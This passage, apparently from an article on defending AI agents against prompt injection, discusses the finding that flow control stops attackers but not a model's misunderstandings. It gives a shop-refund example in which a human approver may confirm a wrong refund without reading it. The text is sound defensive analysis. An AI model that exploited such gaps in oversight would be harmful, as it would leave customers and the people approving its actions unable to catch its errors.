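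Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and conclude that flow control can replace human approval as a defense against attackers, but not against a model's misunderstandings. The shop could require an order number in every refund request, or show Maya the full name and the item before it pays. If Ana had complained in writing, the server could compare the order with her complaint. After a phone call there is no such record, and if Maya confirms the prompt without reading it, the shop may learn of the mistake only when Ana calls again to ask about her refund.
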